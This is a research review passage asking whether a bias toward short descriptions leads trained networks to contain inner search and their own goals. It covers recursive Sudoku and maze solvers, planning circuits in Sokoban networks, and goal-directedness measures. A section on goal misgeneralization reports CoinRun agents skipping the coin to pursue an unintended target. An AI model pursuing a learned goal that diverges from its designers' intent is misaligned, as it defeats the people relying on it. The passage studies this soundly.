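### Whether a large volume means a short description

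In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that the fewer parameters a method needs, the more are free to vary, and the more likely training is to find it. Ivan Vendrov replies in a comment that gradient descent with weight decay finds small weights rather than short descriptions. He adds that if most parameters were free, a network with a tenth or a hundredth as many parameters could be trained to imitate GPT-3, but in practice performance dropped sharply when networks were shrunk by more than a factor of about two.

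Lucius Bushnaq answers that if half of all directions in weight space are free, the volume is already enormous. A free direction may also involve many weights changing together, in which case one cannot delete any single weight. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result in which adjusting 200 numbers, each of which changed many weights, adapted a language model with 335 million parameters to a new task at 90% of full performance. This result concerns a change to a network rather than the whole network, but it shows that counting removable weights can greatly underestimate how compressible something is.

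Bushnaq's answer doesn't establish that shorter programs have more free directions. In a network consisting of one matrix, every setting of the weights computes a different function. A matrix of all 1s has a very short description but takes up no more volume than a matrix of random numbers. The 2018 paper likewise requires a nonlinear map from weights to functions. Volume measures how many settings compute the same function, which depends on the architecture.

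An ordinary network needs a separate set of weights for each step of a repeated computation. If a task applies the same 50-bit rule at each of 20 steps, a program with a loop takes about 50 bits, but by the volume argument an ordinary network takes about 1,000. A bias toward large volumes can therefore work against the short, looping programs that a length penalty favors.

Goodfire considers it likely that a bounded program search could match any network's predictions with a modest number of extra bits, but doubts that networks in general could do the same for a bounded program search. There is no proof that they can, even for Transformers that write out intermediate steps. Musat's results for looped networks are also partly negative. If the weights are drawn independently for wider and wider networks, either almost none of the networks have small weights, or almost all of them never produce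 any output.

A participant in the discussion *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* objects that gradient descent is typically a completely different learning algorithm from sampling weights that fit the data, because it only moves locally. Mingard and colleagues' comparison suggests that the two agree fairly well on many datasets. The objection is stronger for solutions that are useless until nearly complete.

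### Solutions that training cannot reach

Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how easily an outer search can find a program. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms both move through small changes, so they need a path from the starting point along which the score mostly improves. A very good program can be unreachable if all the programs close to it do badly. Parity of 16-bit strings is an example, because a program that tracks only 15 of the bits does no better than guessing on random strings.

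An inner search may also be hard to find because its parts may not help separately. It has to generate candidates, predict their results, score them and pick the best. Suppose each of these four parts takes 20 bits to specify. A random search could find them one at a time in about 4 · 2^20 (four million) attempts if each part improved the program's score by itself, but it would need about 2^80 (10^24) attempts if none helped until all four were present.

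This objection applies to the third view even where an inner search would be the shortest solution. But the parts of a search can be useful separately. A network might learn to predict the results of actions because prediction helps with other things, and a rough score is useful even for a single plan. Once a network has both, comparing just two plans helps, and each further plan adds a small improvement.

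Hubinger and colleagues say that how easily training can find a given algorithm depends heavily on how well it escapes local optima. They also expect inner search to be easier to find in larger networks, which can represent more algorithms. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov argues that recursive problem-solving strengthens the bias toward inner search, but only in recurrent networks.

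### Very small recursive networks

In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau tests a network that applies a small set of weights many times. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) repeatedly revises a draft answer and a separate working state. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, a four-layer version solved 79.5%. A two-layer version with proportionally more repetitions solved 87.4%, with half the parameters and about the same computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the larger network's lower score to overfitting, because it had too little data for its size.

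*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) mentions in its review of later work that running TRM for far more steps than in training keeps raising the share of hard Sudokus it solves. A model that only stored answers would not improve with extra steps, so this result fits the view that a shorter description helps when the same rule applies at every step.

But even the small network has more than enough capacity to memorize. It has about five million weights, and its training set contains 1,000 original puzzles plus altered copies. A completed Sudoku grid takes at most 257 bits, so the original answers would fit into 257,000 bits. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the draft answer and the working state into one, accuracy fell to 71.9%. In runs by Glass and colleagues, a plain version with a single state solved over 99% of the training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of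 the test puzzles by the end of training.

Glass and colleagues kept the single state but made some parts of it change quickly and others slowly. The network reads its answer only from the slow parts, and the speeds vary randomly during training, so intermediate results have to persist over many steps before they can affect the answer. This version beat their retrained TRM, which reached 88.3%, by 3.8 percentage points, with the same number of parameters and the same computation. The averaging that slows the state has no learned weights, so a smaller network cannot explain the improvement over the plain version, and how information could reach the answer mattered more here than the number of weights.

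## Whether trained solvers contain search and goals

A small recursive network can solve more Sudokus when it runs for extra steps, but those steps might either compare candidate answers or just reapply a rule without comparing any. Finding out which requires examining what the network computes. Researchers have done this for several maze solvers and game players, and found that at least one kind of network plans.

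### What would count as evidence

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that a system plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for such plans, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal values to predict something, such as which way the network will later push a box. A probe can succeed by using values that only correlate with the behavior, so researchers also change the internal values and check whether the network's behavior changes as predicted.

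Finding a plan inside a network doesn't show which goal the plan serves. If the base objective and the program's own objective lead to the same actions, behavior can't distinguish them. Researchers need to test a situation where the two lead to different actions, or examine directly how the network scores its plans.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, the objective an observer would infer from a system's actions. Everything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective could be to behave like a bottle cap. That description is true but uninformative, so a useful test of agency has to rule out objectives like it.

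### Agency as the shorter description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a comparison of description lengths. They describe a system's actions in two ways. A *device* is a direct mapping from observations to actions. An *agent* is a goal, from which the observer works out the best actions. In the most general version, a description of l bits gets a prior weight of 2^(-l). If agents and devices start with equal odds, Bayes's rule gives

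$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over all devices. Each bit by which the agent description is shorter doubles the odds of agency.

They tried a simpler version on a grid with walls and four colored balloons, which were the only possible goals. Devices could react only to the square ahead and their own last move, which still allows more than 10^14 deterministic devices. The table shows their results converted to bits.

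| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

The roundabout path still looks like an agent's because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The switch to a different balloon looks like an agent's behavior only if the observer allows agents to change goals. Otherwise, the agent description takes 133 bits, and the device description is shorter.

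This resembles the compression argument for inner search, since a goal can be shorter to describe than the behavior it produces. But here the observer does the planning. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without tree search. It plays well, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, so an observer may describe it as an agent even if it only reacts. The test therefore cannot detect inner search.

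Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on what the observer penalizes. If the observer penalizes only length, a device program can contain a planner and a goal, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of the planner. If the observer also penalizes devices for running time but doesn't penalize agents for planning time, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of the goal twice to compensate.

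A later measure drops program length altogether. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system that chooses among k actions at each step, its MEG with respect to a utility function U is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\right].$$

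Here π is the system's policy, and d_t is its action in state s_t. The comparison policy π_β pursues U as competently as β specifies and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better this policy predicts the system than random guessing does. A mouse that chooses between left and right and always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, while one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats.

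The score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Every deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, which is the bottle-cap problem again. A system can also score low because the observer didn't measure the outcome it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that examining a network's algorithm could have advantages over measuring its behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, because it is also hard to define where goal-directedness begins in terms of mechanisms.

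### Mazes solved without comparing paths

The compression argument's leading example was a program that finds its way through a maze, so trained maze solvers are a natural test of it. In *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996) used Levin search to solve mazes with many more states and obstacles than earlier researchers had managed. It easily outperformed Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. An adaptive version made instructions from successful programs more probable in later searches.

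These mazes were partially observable, meaning the agent perceives only part of its situation at any moment, so a program would have to build a map before it could compare whole routes. A short program is more likely to react to nearby walls, as the hand-on-the-wall rule does. The results show that a search with a length penalty can find maze solvers, but they are not evidence that the solvers themselves search.

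More is known about the algorithm in a later maze solver, a neural network. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images of 9-by-9 mazes. Each network applies one block of four layers up to 30 times in training and can apply it more times afterward. To train the block to do the same job at every repetition, the method gives the network the maze again each time and starts part of the training from half-finished answers.

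The best networks solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes and 74% of 201-by-201 mazes. Of the 26 failures at the larger size, 20 had a single wrong pixel. Networks that received the maze only once failed on the 59-by-59 mazes. Training used a small amount of weight decay and no description-length penalty, but sharing one block across all repetitions kept the number of weights down.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* identifies the algorithm in a network of this type. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes the rule, which at each step discards every open square that has only one remaining neighbor, unless it is the start or the goal. All the dead ends shrink from their tips at the same time, one square per step, until only the path is left.

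Dead-end filling never represents two routes and chooses between them. The post about it calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, though its range of possible goals is very limited. The network isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't generate or score candidates.

Mazes with loops are a stricter test because every square in a loop has at least two neighbors, so dead-end filling leaves the loop in its answer. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran one of Bansal and colleagues' networks on 143,000 mazes, many of them with loops. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of the mazes, including ones where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer.

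The match is only approximate, however. In training, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues moved it elsewhere, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. They also trained new networks on mazes with some loops. These networks were more accurate overall but generalized less well to larger mazes, and no known algorithm clearly matched their output.

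The maze results support half of the compression argument. Reusing a few weights many times produced a solver that works on unseen mazes instead of memorizing routes. But the solver uses a local rule, dead-end filling, that needs no inner search. The rule is also a shortcut, since it was right on every training maze but fails on mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. Dead-end filling is simple, but nobody has compared its length in these networks with that of other algorithms.

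Bansal and colleagues also tried a loss that penalized running time by giving more weight to errors at later repetitions. The resulting networks solved over 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes, but none of the 59-by-59 ones. This preliminary experiment didn't establish whether the penalty changed the algorithm or just made the same one less reliable.

### Sokoban networks that plan

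Sokoban is a better place to look for inner search. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network called DRC that learns the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

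Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's values for a single square, which direction the next box on that square will leave in, if any. The probes did far better than probes that read the board directly. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves, the predicted routes became more accurate.

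They then edited the plans. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added values to the network that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. With edits to the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels. When the choice was how to push a box, the edits worked in 80.6% of levels. Random edits of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively, so the network acts on these plans.

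Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network plans. Each of its 96 channels is a grid with one value per square of the board. Most of the 59 channels that hold plans stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what all 59 had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

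The planning proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Small filters, which are grids of weights, extend each path by a square or so at a time, preferring to continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

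Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they made the value at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. When they cut the connections that let one direction suppress another, two equally good routes both stayed active.

This is good evidence of inner search, because the network represents alternative routes at the same time, their values determine which one is selected, and the selected route controls the moves. The Sokoban network is still closer to dead-end filling than the word "search" suggests, since both work by applying local filters repeatedly. The difference is that the network also represents competing alternatives.

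Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with the values in its plan channels serving as its learned objective. These values differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every move. The plan channels don't represent a path's length. The network takes whichever route connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

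The evidence for an objective is weaker than the evidence for search. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective, whereas this network's preference for short routes lies in how fast its filters extend paths. The mismatch with the reward is also harmless, as Taufeeque and colleagues say, because the network still tries to put boxes on targets.

Training did not penalize description length here either. But the filters are small, and the network uses the same ones on every square and in each of its three passes, so a general way of extending paths takes few weights. Taufeeque and colleagues made these filters 1.4 times as strong, and a network trained on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that reusing weights shortens the description of search. Planning may not require reusing weights over time, though, because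 Bush and colleagues also found signs of it in a ResNet, an image network that doesn't repeat its layers.

### Chess, language models and optimization on the context

Evidence from other networks covers less of the planning process. Bush and colleagues cite a study by Erik Jenner and colleagues that found look-ahead, or representations of future moves, in a chess-playing network. They note that the study didn't investigate a wider ability to plan. A network could represent one likely continuation without comparing it with others, so look-ahead alone is weaker evidence of inner search than the competing routes in Sokoban.

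*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies probes to a language model that moves through a grid toward a goal. The model's activations contain a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the probes could also decode plans several steps long. As the model reasoned, information about the map gave way to information about the next action. But accurate probes don't show how much a network relies on the information they decode. In Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network, using a probe to edit the network's representation of the player's path changed the next move as intended in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for editing the plan channels directly.

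Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that some Transformers learn from examples in their context by running an optimizer that fits a line to them as the network processes the text. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to find w in y = wx. Gradient descent on half the summed squared error, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If each layer carries out one such step, the network contains an optimizer whose objective is to fit the examples.

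Correct answers don't establish that a trained solver contains an optimizer. Ridge regression, which matched the more general Transformers in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, has a formula that gives the answer without trying successive values of the weights w. Telling whether a solver uses such a formula or an iterative search requires tracing its intermediate steps. Even if a solver does contain an optimizer, the optimizer improves a single estimate for the current context, and its objective is close to the one used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues don't regard it as agentic, and it gives little reason to expect a goal beyond the prediction task.

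### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

Experiments on goals usually begin with a deliberate ambiguity, as in the red-door example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the standard ones in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level while still dodging obstacles competently, so their skills had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal.

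In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents preferred the gem, so they had learned to follow color rather than shape.

A length penalty would predict both results if "go right" takes fewer bits than "find the coin", and "yellow" fewer than "line". But color and direction may also be easier for a network to learn, whatever their length in a programming language. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because nobody measured the lengths of the competing goals or penalized length in training. They show that a network can learn an unintended goal that fits the training data, but not that training selects the shortest such goal.

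The CoinRun results don't show inner search either. A rule such as "move right and jump over obstacles" would produce the same behavior without comparing any plans. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a related network that had learned to find cheese in mazes, and found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. Changing those channels gave them only partial control of the network, because it pursued several goals depending on the context. This is closer to the messy kind of goal-directedness that Carlsmith describes than to a planner with a single, replaceable goal.

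Measures of goal-directedness don't resolve the ambiguity either. On the original CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" lead to the same moves, so both predict the agent equally well. MacDermott and colleagues found a related problem in a small grid world where the reward covered a strip of up to four squares. As the strip grew, the best policy looked less directed at the true reward. It still looked strongly directed at a narrower goal, the nearest squares of the strip, because it always went there. They suggest that changing the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

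Knutson and colleagues propose goal misgeneralization as a possible cause of their maze network's failures on mazes with loops. The term fits loosely at best, because a network that fills dead ends has no evident goal that could be wrong, only a method that stops working when its assumptions fail.

### How description length entered these experiments

The solvers differ in how much pressure they were under to be short, and researchers have not examined all of them equally closely.

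| Work | Treatment of length | Evidence about inner search |
|---|---|---|
| Wiering and Schmidhuber | Penalized, along with the logarithm of running time | None either way |
| Bansal and colleagues | No penalty, but one block shared across repetitions | Mostly matches a local rule |
| Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues | No penalty, but filters shared across squares and passes | Competing routes that control behavior |
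| Jenner and colleagues | No penalty | Look-ahead |
| von Oswald and colleagues | No penalty | Step-by-step fitting of the context |
| Langosco and colleagues | No penalty | None either way |

None of these studies varied a description-length penalty and then looked for inner search. The networks with the most thoroughly documented planning had no such penalty, so it isn't necessary for inner search. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee inner search either, since the maze networks shared theirs and learned to fill dead ends. The task may matter more, because one local rule always works in a maze without loops, while the best push in Sokoban depends on what happens many moves later.

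The missing experiment could be done on a small scale by training Sokoban networks with several strengths of a penalty like Shaw and colleagues', then applying Bush and colleagues' probes and edits to each. If a length penalty favors inner search, networks with a heavier penalty should rely more on competing plans than networks with a lighter one. The networks compared must be equally successful, because a heavy penalty could also make a network too weak to plan. A negative result would still be ambiguous, because gradient descent can miss a short solution even when the penalty strongly favors it, as it did with parity.
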